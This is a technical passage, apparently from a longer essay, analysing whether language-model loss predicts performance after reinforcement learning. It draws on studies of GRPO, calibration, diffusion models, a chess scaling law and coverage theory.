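On a fresh batch, the current model is the one that wrote the attempts, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. Each $J_i$ is then just $A_i$, and $J$ is the average advantage. That average is always zero, because GRPO subtracted the group mean. With 100 attempts at a problem, the numbers look like this:

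| Correct attempts | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9.95 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 20 | +2.00 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 80 | +0.50 | −2.00 | 0 |
| 99 | +0.10 | −9.95 | 0 |

Training still works because the gradient isn't zero. It raises the probability of correct attempts and lowers that of wrong ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) points out that rare successes get strong reinforcement and rare failures get strong penalties. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) works out that the updates increase $2\arcsin\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the success rate. This quantity rises from 0.20 at a 1% success rate to 2.94 at 99%. Since it is a rescaled success rate, a developer may as well report the success rate itself.

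*ExTra* (2026) shows that if all the attempts at a problem fail, or all succeed, the advantages in GRPO are all zero and even the gradient disappears. The training signal is therefore the same for a problem the model never solves as for one it always solves.

Some versions of the objective have non-zero values, but these are no more useful. *PrAg-PO* (2026) uses a version, common in RL software, that gives every token equal weight, so long attempts count for more. If half the attempts are correct and 100 tokens long, and the other half are wrong and 300 tokens long, the value is −0.5 before any KL penalty, because the wrong attempts are longer. When developers reuse a batch for several updates, $J$ can rise above zero, but it measures change since the model generated that batch, and the next batch starts from zero again.

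The model writes the attempts, so any average over them mixes changes in the model with changes in the text. Measuring success on a fixed set of held-out problems avoids this, and ScaleRL, a large study of RL compute, fits its curves to that measure.

### Text loss and KL divergence after RL

How much RL changes text loss has to be measured. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured the KL divergence from an initial model to its fine-tuned version on the new task's prompts. This divergence is how much higher the fine-tuned model's next-token loss is than the initial model's, on answers the initial model writes.

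Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with either SFT or GRPO (an RL method), and then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, the RL models had moved less from the initial model and forgotten less. A curve based on KL divergence alone explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among language models, and 96% in a toy image-classification task. The researchers explain that RL reweights answers the model already gives, whereas SFT can pull it towards answers it would hardly ever produce. In the toy task, SFT forgot even less than RL when it was given the correct labels closest to the initial model's own behavior. So forgetting depends on the distribution the model learns, and RL happens to favor one close to the initial model's.

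Chen and colleagues made similar measurements in their comparison of SFT and RL. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, they obtained these figures, where the drop is the average fall in accuracy on other tasks, in percentage points:

| Training task | KL after SFT | Drop after SFT | KL after GRPO | Drop after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 61.1 | 26.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
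| General knowledge (MMLU) | 48.4 | 28.9 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Arithmetic puzzles (Countdown) | 1254.7 | 24.2 | 70.6 | −0.6 |

RL changed the model far less than SFT did on every task, but the link between KL divergence and forgetting is weaker here. GRPO on the arithmetic puzzles produced a larger KL divergence than SFT on instructions, yet the model became slightly better at other tasks. The overall correlation was 0.52. A rise in this kind of loss is a rough warning that a model may have forgotten something, but a poor measure of how much it has gained.

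The direction of the change also depends on the text. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that the base model's original solutions became less likely during RL, whether they were right or wrong. Correct solutions became more likely in the worked example, but a model that comes to favor a few of its many correct solutions can succeed more often while the others become less likely. By contrast, *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) found that perplexity on sentences expressing prior knowledge stayed low or kept falling when models trained on answers generated during GRPO, and rose steadily when they trained on another model's answers.

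*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) has a small case in which reward and loss both rose during RL. GPT-2's average reward rose from 3.15 after SFT to 4.29 after RL, while its text perplexity rose from 122.79 to 147.26, a loss increase of about 0.18 nats. This is one run of a very old model, so it only shows that the effect can occur.

A higher benchmark score isn't always a gain in capability either. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen mathematics model whose benchmark scores improved even though RL had rewarded it for incorrect answers. On MATH-500, whose problems had probably leaked into its pretraining data, perplexity rose on the full text but fell on the answers. The researchers traced the improvement to memorized answers. Llama and OLMo models, which showed no sign of having memorized the test, became worse at predicting both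 the full text and the answers. Because memorization can raise scores even as text loss rises, showing that RL can improve reasoning while raising loss requires problems the model hasn't seen.

### Calibration after RL

Next-token loss encourages calibration, but RL with checked answers does not. A model is calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. When a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a model minimizes its expected loss by giving heads a probability of 0.6. If it instead earns 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, it does best by always guessing heads, which means giving heads a probability of 1.

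*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's report on GPT-4, the best-known example, for the finding that instruction tuning and RL from human feedback can hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 and found that the base model was well calibrated on individual wordings of a question, while the chat model's answers depended more on the wording.

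RL with checked answers can have the same effect. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and tested it on competition mathematics. The model became more accurate, but its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and its calibration error from 0.312 to 0.362.

Next-token loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes, so a model can answer more questions correctly and still have a higher loss. On questions with two possible answers, a model that is right 60% of the time, with 60% confidence, has an average loss of 0.67 nats. A model that is right 70% of the time, with 98% confidence, has an average loss of 1.19 nats, because when it is wrong, it has given the correct answer a probability of only 2%.

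The damage to calibration comes from what the reward leaves out, so a different reward can avoid it. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) based the reward on differences in the model's confidence between tokens. This improved calibration without harming accuracy on school mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

### Ability that appears only after reasoning

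Ordinary next-token loss measures how well a reasoning model predicts existing text without first writing the chain of thought it would normally use on a hard problem. If the model gives a correct one-token answer a probability of 0.05 without that reasoning and 0.9 with it, reasoning reduces the loss on that answer from 3.0 to 0.1 nats, but ordinary evaluation records only the higher loss.

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) provide evidence of this gap in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*. They tested a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. It scored 48.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, when it answered directly, and 68.9% when it reasoned first. When it predicted the next token of mathematical text directly, it was right on 41.6% of the easiest group of test tokens and 20.4% of the hardest, compared with 41.9% and 20.7% for the Qwen model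 it came from. These are accuracies rather than losses, but they suggest that the training that improved the model's reasoning barely changed its ordinary next-token prediction.

"Reinforcement Pre-Training" (RPT) asks the model to reason before it predicts a token and rewards it if the prediction matches the text, so any document can supply RL problems. The training data consisted of 4,428 competition problems with solutions, and a smaller model filtered out tokens that were easy to predict. Before this training, the Qwen model's accuracy on the easiest group of tokens was 3.3% when it reasoned about the next token. Afterward it was 45.1%, better than direct prediction. Accuracy also improved smoothly with training compute.

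Continuing ordinary next-token training on the same material lowered the Qwen model's score on a separate set of reasoning problems from 51.2 to 10.7, and RL afterward raised it only to 13.0. The RPT model scored 56.3 before RL and 58.3 after. Training on the standard objective can therefore severely damage a reasoning model. The written solutions may have taught the Qwen model to skip its long chains of thought, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

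RPT's reward is still all-or-nothing, so it does not directly optimize loss. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, bring the two closer together. Their model writes a thought $c$ before a token $x_t$, and the reward is the improvement in log-probability:

$$r(c) = \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) - \log \bar{p}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the preceding text and $\bar{p}$ is a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without a thought. Averaged over real text, the reward equals the reduction in next-token loss due to the thought. A thought that makes the model more confident in the wrong token lowers the reward.

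Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied RLP to a Qwen base model with 1.7 billion parameters. Its average score on mathematics and science benchmarks rose from 30.3% to 36.0%, while continued pretraining on the same tokens raised it to 30.9%. After identical supervised fine-tuning and RL, the RLP model scored 42.5% and the continued-pretraining model scored 39.9%. In another comparison, continued pretraining used about 35 times as much data to match RLP's compute, and the resulting model scored 38.0%, compared with 42.1% for RLP.

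Text loss also fell, from 1.77 to 1.50 nats on Wikipedia text and from 1.06 to 0.86 on reasoning text. Hatamizadeh and colleagues attribute this to the thoughts. If the RLP model wrote thoughts during the test and the base model didn't, part of the improvement comes from extra computation at prediction time, and the new losses don't belong on an ordinary scaling curve.

Loss after reasoning is also harder to define. A token's probability is an average over all the thoughts the model might write, and nobody can compute that average in full. Suppose there are two equally likely thoughts, and the correct token has a probability of 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. Its overall probability is 0.5, for a loss of 0.69 nats. Averaging the two losses instead gives 1.20 nats. The average loss is an upper bound on the true loss, and RLP's reward uses it.

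### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models raise the same difficulty during pretraining. The most common kind, masked diffusion models, learn to fill in tokens hidden at random. To generate text, they start with every token hidden and fill them in over a series of steps, often several at a time, which can make them faster than ordinary left-to-right models.

A masked diffusion model can produce the same text in a huge number of orders, so the text's probability is a sum over all of them. Researchers usually report the average loss over random orders, which is an upper bound for the same reason as in the example with two thoughts. Random orders are also unrealistic. *DUEL* (Turok, Schiff and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading models reveal tokens by a fixed rule, such as taking the most confident predictions first.

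If a fixed rule chooses which position to fill next, only one order can produce a given text, so the loss can be calculated exactly. DUEL replays the generation process, reveals the true token at each chosen position, and adds up the log-probabilities. The result is the loss of the model together with that rule, so the same network has a different loss under a different rule.

How efficient a model appears depends heavily on how its loss is measured. On models from an earlier study, the usual bound implied that masked diffusion needed 15.9 times the compute of ordinary models to reach the same loss. Turok and colleagues used the exact loss and got 9.4 times. Scoring multiple-choice answers with exact loss also raised the accuracy of LLaDA-8B, a large diffusion model, on all six tasks they tried, so the bound had understated what the same network could do.

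Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, trained about 1,700 models to measure the gap again. They estimated that diffusion models need 17.8 times as much compute as autoregressive models to reach the same loss when the diffusion loss is measured by its upper bound, and 12.8 times as much when it is measured exactly. On their fitted curves, using the exact loss lowers the diffusion model's result by only about 0.05 nats, from 2.83 to 2.78, compared with 2.38 for an autoregressive model with the same compute. Because loss falls so slowly with compute, a small error in measuring loss causes a large error in estimated efficiency.

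Wang and colleagues narrowed the gap further with block diffusion models, which write blocks of text from left to right and use diffusion only within each block. With a more efficient architecture, the factor was 7.8 for blocks of 32 tokens and 3.0 for blocks of 4. Some of this narrowing is expected because a model with one-token blocks would write strictly from left to right. Lower loss also went with higher benchmark accuracy in their experiments.

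Perplexity comparisons between different kinds of diffusion are less reliable. In *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026) studied Duo, which replaces tokens with random ones during training instead of hiding them, and can revise its choices as it writes. To match an ordinary model's perplexity, Duo needed about 23 times as much compute, and masked diffusion about 14 times. But when they fine-tuned 1.7-billion-parameter models on school mathematics, Duo scored 65.8% on GSM8K, the ordinary model 62.9%, and masked diffusion 58.8%. With 1,319 test questions, Duo's lead over the ordinary model could easily be chance, but its lead over masked diffusion probably isn't. The ordinary model was clearly best on all six multiple-choice tests. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that perplexity is informative within one kind of diffusion but can mislead across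 kinds, because each has its own bound.

*Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) finds a lower fitted loss floor for diffusion models than for ordinary ones, and suggests that diffusion models could overtake ordinary ones at very large scales. But the entropy of a text doesn't depend on the model. If two kinds of model have different fitted floors on the same text, at least one floor isn't the entropy, and a forecast that extrapolates from the difference needs evidence from much larger models.

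## Does a base model's loss predict its performance after reinforcement learning?

RL can raise a model's text loss while improving its answers, but the loss before RL could still predict how well the model performs afterwards. The best evidence is a chess experiment in which pretraining loss predicted success after RL very closely. However, every model in that experiment learned from the same games and went through the same later training. Other experiments show that different pretraining data can change what RL achieves, but none compares base models with the same loss.

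### A reasoning model that plays chess

A direct test requires putting many base models of varying quality through the same RL. This is very expensive with language models, and web text is so mixed that it's hard to tell whether a skill came from pretraining or from RL. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess instead. Small models can play chess reasonably well, and a program can check every move.

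Their training pipeline copied that of a reasoning model. In pretraining, transformers learned to predict the next token in records of human chess games from Lichess. The loss on held-out games therefore measures how well a model predicts what people play, including their mistakes. Each move took four tokens: the piece, its starting square, its destination, and a flag for special cases such as check. The team trained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on about 200 million to 52 billion tokens.

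SFT then taught the models to reason in chess moves, without natural language, by writing out several lines of play before choosing one. For each of 33,000 puzzles, a pretrained model proposed possible continuations. The team merged these into a tree, wrote the tree out as a sequence of moves, and added the best continuation as the answer.

The team ran RL with GRPO on about 62,000 puzzles. Each puzzle has a single correct line of play, and the model earned a reward of 1 only if all its moves matched that line. The models had 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters and started from checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining, which gave 36 combinations of pretraining and RL.

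### The law and its terms

Within each run, the success rate rose roughly in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of RL compute. Shen and colleagues combined the 36 lines into one formula:

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

$R$ is pass@1 after RL on a set of 554 medium-to-hard puzzles. $L$ is the pretraining loss, $N$ the number of parameters and $T$ the number of pretraining tokens. $C_{\text{RL}}$ is the compute spent on RL, and $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference amount that the team fixed at $10^{20}$ operations. When $C_{\text{RL}}$ equals $C_{\text{ref}}$, the bracket is zero and the predicted success rate is $f(L)$. The slope $g(N,T)$ is how much the success rate rises each time RL compute grows tenfold.

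The fitted form of $f$ is an exponential:

$$f(L) = 0.031 + 129.85\,e^{-12.85L}$$

The formula predicts a success rate of 14% at a pretraining loss of 0.55 and 24% at a loss of 0.50. These losses are much lower than those of language models because chess moves are more predictable than words. The team estimated the lowest possible loss at 0.41, where the formula predicts a success rate of 68%, so even the best possible predictor of human play would fail many of the puzzles after this much RL.

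The slope depends on the logarithms of the number of pretraining tokens, $T$, and the number of parameters, $N$. When the team refitted the law four times, leaving out one model size each time, ten times the tokens raised the slope by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points, and ten times the parameters raised it by 0.4 to 1.4 points.

Because loss does not appear in $g$, the law allows two models with equal loss to respond differently to RL. If one has a tenth of the parameters but saw ten times the tokens, the two should score the same at the reference compute, but the smaller model should gain a little under one percentage point more for each further tenfold increase in compute. This difference is small, so within this experiment loss explains most of the difference between base models' scores after RL.

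### How good is the fit?

The rank correlation between pretraining loss and pass@1 had a magnitude of 0.92 after SFT and before any RL, 0.93 at $10^{16}$ operations of RL, and 0.99 at $10^{20}$. RL therefore mostly kept the models in the same order. The slopes correlated at 0.84 with the logarithm of pretraining tokens.

The rise to 0.99 is weaker evidence than it looks because it relies partly on extrapolated scores. By the team's formula for compute, a 20-million-parameter model would use less than $10^{19}$ operations in the longest RL run, which was 5,000 steps, so its score at $10^{20}$ comes from extending the fitted line. Better-pretrained models also have steeper lines, so extending them all spreads the models further apart in roughly the order of their loss. This alone could explain some of the rise.

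Predictions for runs left out of the fit are more convincing. The team predicted each run from the other 35, with a typical error of 1.0 percentage point when they used the measured loss and 1.9 points when they first had to predict the loss from model size and data. The law also did well on models with 32 million and 410 million parameters, sizes the team hadn't used to fit it.

However, predicting a larger model from smaller ones was harder. When the team left out all runs of one size, the error was between 1.3 and 1.7 points for the three smaller sizes but 4.8 points for the 680-million-parameter model. Forecasters care most about this case because they usually want to predict the performance of a model larger than any that exists.

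The straight lines also can't continue forever, because no success rate exceeds 100%. On the easiest puzzles, the larger models soon approached their limit and their slopes shrank, which broke the relationship with pretraining tokens. Shen and colleagues therefore treat the law as a local trend on puzzles that the models have not yet mastered. They could estimate where the curves would level off only for the 20-million-parameter models. The estimated ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% and were higher for models with lower pretraining loss.

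### What RL did to the moves

The law predicts pass@1. Pass@16 followed a different pattern, rising sharply at the start of RL for the 20-million-parameter model but staying almost flat, and sometimes falling slightly, for larger models. More pretraining often raised pass@16 more than further RL with the same compute.

Before RL began, loss predicted pass@16 better than it predicted pass@1. Among the models that had been through SFT, a curve based on loss explained 89% of the variation in pass@16 and 77% in pass@1. This makes sense if pretraining largely determines which solutions a model can find in several attempts, while RL makes it more likely to find one on the first attempt. The theory of coverage makes this idea more precise.

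The base model's strength also affects how a developer should divide compute between pretraining and RL. For the 20-million-parameter model, the RL share of compute that gave the best pass@1 rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. With a small budget, further pretraining helped more because the model was still too weak for RL to work well. With a larger budget, the returns to pretraining had diminished, so RL was the better use of the extra compute.

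Shen and colleagues estimated a 50-million-parameter model's probability for every legal move, averaged over 128 samples of its written reasoning, to see how RL changed its choice of move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened a correct move that was already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, RL more often raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that was already the model's top choice while the correct move stayed outside the top three.

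In one hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave about 95% of its probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. SFT spread the probability over many moves, and RL then made the right move the most likely. If RL just sharpened the model's existing probabilities by the same amount everywhere, the log-probabilities before and after RL would lie on a straight line, but after 750 steps a straight line explained only 56% of the variation.

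So pretraining loss predicted the average score over hundreds of puzzles, even though RL affected individual puzzles very differently. Evidence from language models also suggests that the effect on individual problems is hard to predict. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) correlated the gains on each problem with various signals available beforehand. The best signal from the base model had a correlation of 0.36 for one base model and 0.17 for another. The gains of a different post-trained version of the same base model correlated more strongly, at 0.52 and 0.34. That advantage shrank but did not disappear when the two sets of gains were calculated using separate samples from the base model.

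### The same pattern in mathematics

Shen and colleagues repeated the test with a language model because chess has exact answers and a tiny vocabulary, and requires no knowledge of the world. They trained an OLMo-2 model with about 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, 70% of them mathematical web text. They took 14 checkpoints, from 10 billion to 200 billion tokens, and briefly trained each one further with a falling learning rate, as developers do at the end of pretraining. They then put every checkpoint through the same SFT and RL on mathematics problems.

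The results resembled those in chess. Checkpoints with lower pretraining loss had higher pass@1 on 500 held-out problems after RL, and the relationship tightened with more RL compute. The slope rose almost linearly with the logarithm of pretraining tokens.

This is good evidence that more pretraining helps RL, but weaker evidence that loss is the right way to measure pretraining. All 14 checkpoints came from one run of one model. Loss fell during the run as tokens and compute rose, so ranking the checkpoints by any of the three gives practically the same order. The chess experiment can better separate loss from tokens and compute because it has four model sizes, and a small model trained on a lot of data can reach the same loss as a larger one trained on less.

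Neither experiment compares different kinds of pretraining data. The 36 runs behind the law all drew on the same collection of chess games. Shen and colleagues point out that one could filter the games by the players' ratings, which would allow a natural test. A model trained on beginners' games and one trained on masters' games might reach the same loss on a common set of games and still respond differently to RL.

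Both experiments also held the SFT and RL recipes fixed, and neither used a model much larger than 1 billion parameters. The constants won't carry over to language models. In chess, the part of the loss due to limited data shrank in proportion to the number of tokens raised to the power −0.68, compared with −0.28 in Hoffmann's formula for text.

### Different pretraining data, different results

Training data already shifts the relation between loss and test scores for base models, so it probably matters for RL too. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) trained 8-billion-parameter language models from scratch on a trillion tokens each. The baseline used a general corpus of web text, mathematics and code. For the other models, the team replaced a fifth of this corpus with questions and worked answers. They then put the baseline and one of the other models through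 the same SFT and RL.

The baseline averaged 37.9% on eight tests of mathematics, science and programming, compared with 56.7% for the model that had seen worked answers in pretraining. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, the baseline scored 12.3% and the other model 45.2%. Even with twice as much SFT as the weakest of the models pretrained with reasoning data, the baseline did worse than that model.

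A scaling law that counts only parameters and tokens would predict the same loss for these two models, and so the same performance after RL. The performance prediction would be badly wrong. But Akter and colleagues did not report the pretraining losses, and the models already differed before any later training, with average scores of 52.7% and 64.1% on a broader set of tests. The stronger model would very likely have had lower loss on worked solutions, though the baseline might have had lower loss on ordinary web text because it was trained on more of it.

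Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled the data much more finely by generating arithmetic word problems. They trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of these problems. They set each problem's difficulty by its number of operations, and could place the same arithmetic in a story about a zoo or a school. They counted a solution as correct only if every step and the final answer were right.

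In one experiment, the pretraining data included zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations and school problems with only 2. The school problems made up 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of that data. RL then used equal numbers of zoo and school problems of every difficulty. When school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL failed to teach the models to solve harder ones. At 1%, RL succeeded even on school problems with 20 operations.

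Such a difference could barely change the average loss. Suppose school problems make up 1% of the validation text, and a model trained on almost none of them has a loss on them 0.5 nats higher than a model trained on more. This raises its average loss by only 0.005 nats, about a tenth of the predicted difference between Gopher and Chinchilla. Measuring the loss on school problems alone would show the gap. Zhang and colleagues don't give the base models' losses for these mixtures, so we can't check how large the gap was.

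They also varied how many fairly hard problems the models saw in pretraining, then ran RL on slightly harder ones. More hard problems in pretraining always led to better results after RL, but not to larger gains from RL. The gain was largest when hard problems made up 20% of the pretraining data, where RL raised pass@128 on the hardest test problems by more than 22 percentage points. Models that had seen more hard problems started from a higher level and improved less. So a measure that predicts the final score perfectly could still predict the gain from RL poorly, and developers need to know the gain when deciding whether to pay for RL.

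### General text or relevant text?

In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) followed over 100 models with 1 or 4 billion parameters from pretraining on educational web pages through to RL on mathematics. For the 1-billion-parameter models, results after RL improved strongly up to about 80 billion pretraining tokens and very little after that. The base models' accuracy on standard multiple-choice tests levelled off similarly, rising from about 46% to 52% between 20 and 80 billion tokens and by less than one point over the next 80 billion.

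Shen and colleagues suggest that their law can explain this kind of saturation. If performance after RL depends on pretraining loss, then as improvements in loss shrink, improvements after RL should shrink too. This seems plausible for mathematics. But on tasks unlike the RL training problems, several of Qi's measures got worse beyond 160 billion tokens. A law in which lower loss always means a better result can't explain that if pretraining loss was still falling.

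Qi and colleagues also added a stage of continued pretraining on mathematical text before SFT. As they used more of this text, the base model's accuracy on the general multiple-choice tests gradually declined because it was forgetting some of what it had learned. But its performance after RL improved until the stage reached about 32 billion tokens. Without any mathematical text, the model could perform worse after RL than after SFT alone on measures that use several attempts.

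The general tests were misleading here, and loss on general web text might well have been too, but loss on mathematical text would probably have predicted the right direction. Shen and colleagues didn't have to choose which kind of text to measure loss on, because their validation games came from the same source as the training games, and all of them involved the skill that RL would later train.

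### Do any of these studies compare models at equal loss?

None of the three studies of pretraining data matched its base models by loss. Akter et al. and Zhang et al. held model size and the number of tokens fixed, and Qi et al. matched either tokens or compute. Their results don't contradict the chess law, but they show that model size and token count can't replace loss as a measure when the data changes, and that loss on general text may not be the right loss to use.

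Some of Qi's models probably had similar losses, though the team didn't try to match them. The table gives each model's loss after general pretraining, as predicted by Hoffmann's formula, and its average accuracy on two mathematics tests. All five models went through the same continued pretraining, SFT and RL.

| Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Predicted loss | Accuracy after SFT | Accuracy after RL |
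|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 80 billion | 2.41 | 12.1% | 18.0% |
| 1 billion | 160 billion | 2.34 | 12.8% | 17.5% |
| 1 billion | 320 billion | 2.29 | 14.1% | 20.1% |
| 4 billion | 80 billion | 2.27 | 11.3% | 15.7% |
| 4 billion | 160 billion | 2.21 | 22.0% | 27.8% |

The 1-billion-parameter model trained on 320 billion tokens and the 4-billion-parameter model trained on 80 billion have almost the same predicted loss, but the smaller model scored 4.4 percentage points higher after RL. Besiroglu's corrected version of the formula makes this more surprising, since it predicts a loss of 2.30 for the smaller model and 2.25 for the larger. The chess law predicts that a model with more pretraining tokens will gain more from RL, but most of the difference in accuracy already existed after SFT.

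I would not conclude much from one pair of models, and the formula's constants come from a different corpus and tokenizer. The larger model's accuracy after RL also rose from 15.7% to 27.8% when its pretraining data doubled, so the run with 80 billion tokens may have gone badly. Still, these results suggest that loss might not correctly rank models of different sizes by their performance after RL, even when they are trained on the same data.

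Two other comparisons of closely matched models used SFT without RL. Two of Akter's reasoning-rich models had almost identical average scores before SFT, 64.09% and 64.07%. After the same SFT, they scored 46.7% and 51.0% on a harder set of tests. The pretraining data of the model that scored 51.0% included some long, high-quality solutions, whose benefit showed only after SFT. Qi and colleagues compared a model fully trained on 40 billion tokens with a checkpoint taken after 40 billion tokens of a longer run. The fully trained model had a base accuracy of 49.4% and the checkpoint 49.1%, but after SFT their pass@16 on the easiest competition problems was 18.0% and 9.4%, respectively. The checkpoint had not yet been through the final part of training, when the learning rate falls. Shen's team avoided this problem by completing that final part separately for each of their 14 checkpoints.

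These are matches in test scores, and models with equal scores can have different losses. Han and colleagues did measure loss in their weight-decay experiments. In three of their five groups, some models with similar losses performed differently after fine-tuning, but the experiments didn't include RL.

One of Zhang's experiments starts every RL run from the same base model, so the loss before RL is identical. That model had learned from problems with up to 10 operations. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations improved pass@128 on harder problems, whereas RL on problems the model could already solve improved only pass@1 on familiar ones. In a similar experiment with zoo and school stories, raising the share of school problems in the RL data from at most 1% to about 10% increased pass@128 on school problems by more than 76 percentage points. So a base model's loss can't predict its performance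 after RL unless the RL data is also specified. The function $f$ in the chess law applies to only one recipe, and a different recipe would need a different function.

A proper test would train models on different data until they reached the same loss on a shared text, then give them identical SFT and RL. If they performed equally well, loss would be a good summary of how pretraining affects performance after RL. If they didn't, repeating the test with models matched by their loss on worked solutions could show whether the problem is loss itself or the text used to measure it.

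### Sampling the base model instead

Developers can also let the base model attempt the problems and count its successes. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that, for checkpoints from early in pretraining, a higher pass@k before RL generally went with a higher pass@k afterwards. It proposes the base model's pass@k as a low-compute way to tell whether RL will be worthwhile. Unlike the loss on general text, pass@k reflects whether pretraining covered the relevant kind of problem.

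According to *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026), the score after SFT does not reliably predict performance after RL, while loss on held-out examples and pass@k with a large $k$ are more informative. Loss has an advantage on very hard problems. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, its pass@16 measured from 16 samples will be zero about 98% of the time, the same score as a model that has no chance of solving it. The loss on a correct written solution can still distinguish the two models.

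## Why can a model with lower loss gain less from reinforcement learning?

RL can reward a correct answer only if the model produces it during training. Loss is an average, so a model can have low loss while giving almost no probability to the correct answers on some problems. Another model may have higher loss but a reasonable chance of success on every problem, which gives RL more correct answers to reward.

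*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) builds a theory around this difference. Coverage is the extent to which a model assigns good answers enough probability to appear within a given number of samples.

### Loss as a mean, coverage as a tail

Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the source of the training text gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $\hat\pi(y \mid x)$ be the model's probability for the same response. Chen and colleagues define

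$$\text{Cov}_N = \Pr_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

$\text{Cov}_N$ is the probability that a response drawn from the source is at least $N$ times as likely under the source as under the model. $N$ represents the number of attempts someone is willing to make. A lower $\text{Cov}_N$ is better because it measures what the model misses.

The average logarithm of the ratio is the KL divergence from source to model, which is the reducible loss summed over the whole response. Coverage, $\text{Cov}_N$, is the probability that this log-ratio is at least $\ln N$, so it measures the tail of the log-ratio's distribution rather than its mean.

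Suppose models B and C have learned from a source A that solves every problem in some set correctly. With $N = 100$, a model misses a response if it gives that response at most 1/100 of the probability A does, which is a log-ratio of at least $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$.

| | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio on correct solutions | 0 on 90% of problems, 10 on the rest | 2 on all problems |
| KL divergence | 1 nat | 2 nats |
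| $\text{Cov}_{100}$ | 10% | 0% |
| pass@1 | 90% | 13.5% |
| pass@100 | 90.0% | over 99.99% |

Model B has a lower loss than Model C and does far better with a single attempt. But on a tenth of the problems, B assigns correct solutions about 1/22,000 of the probability that the source does ($e^{10} \approx 22{,}026$), so even 100 attempts barely help. Model C is mediocre on every problem but has a realistic chance of solving each one, so it overtakes B at 16 attempts.

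RL has the same limit. If GRPO samples eight attempts per problem, about 69% of C's groups contain a correct attempt, compared with only about one in 2,750 of B's groups on the problems it misses. Model B is therefore the worse starting point for both repeated sampling and RL. The example slightly understates how much B could gain from RL because it treats every problem separately, whereas in practice learning to solve one problem can help with another.

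The comparison depends on $N$. At $N = 5$ the threshold is only 1.6, so C misses everything while B still misses 10%.

### What coverage guarantees

Chen and colleagues prove their results for Best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes $N$ responses and a checker picks the best. If $\text{Cov}_{100}$ is at most one half, then with about 920 responses per problem, the model's success rate falls below the source's success rate by at most $\text{Cov}_{100}$ plus one percentage point.

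They also prove that coverage is necessary, but only in the worst case. For any model, there is some reward under which Best-of-N falls short of the source by at least half of $\text{Cov}_{2N}$. That reward accepts only responses the model misses. An ordinary checker accepts any correct solution. A model that misses one solution to a problem can still succeed with another, which is why model B had to miss whole problems.

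Real text also contains wrong answers. If only a tenth of the source's responses are correct, the responses the model misses could all be correct ones, so the share of correct responses it misses could be up to ten times the share it misses overall. And if the corpus hardly covers a task, matching the corpus well won't help with that task.

The theory is less complete for RL. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that current RL methods can fail without coverage, but they leave open what RL needs at a minimum.

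### Why loss says little about long answers

A low enough loss does guarantee good coverage. For $N$ greater than $e$,

$$\text{Cov}_N \le \frac{\text{KL}}{\ln(N/e)}$$

At $N = 100$ the denominator is about 3.6, so the bound is 28% for model B and 55% for model C. The true values are 10% and 0%, so both bounds hold, but they rank the models in the wrong order.

The bound becomes useless for long answers because the KL divergence here covers the whole response and usually grows with its length. At 0.01 nats per token, a 100-token answer has a KL divergence of 1 nat and a 1,000-token answer has 10. The bound for the longer answer is 277%, which rules out nothing because it is above 100%. $N$ would have to be about $10^{44}$ to guarantee that the model misses at most 10% of such answers.

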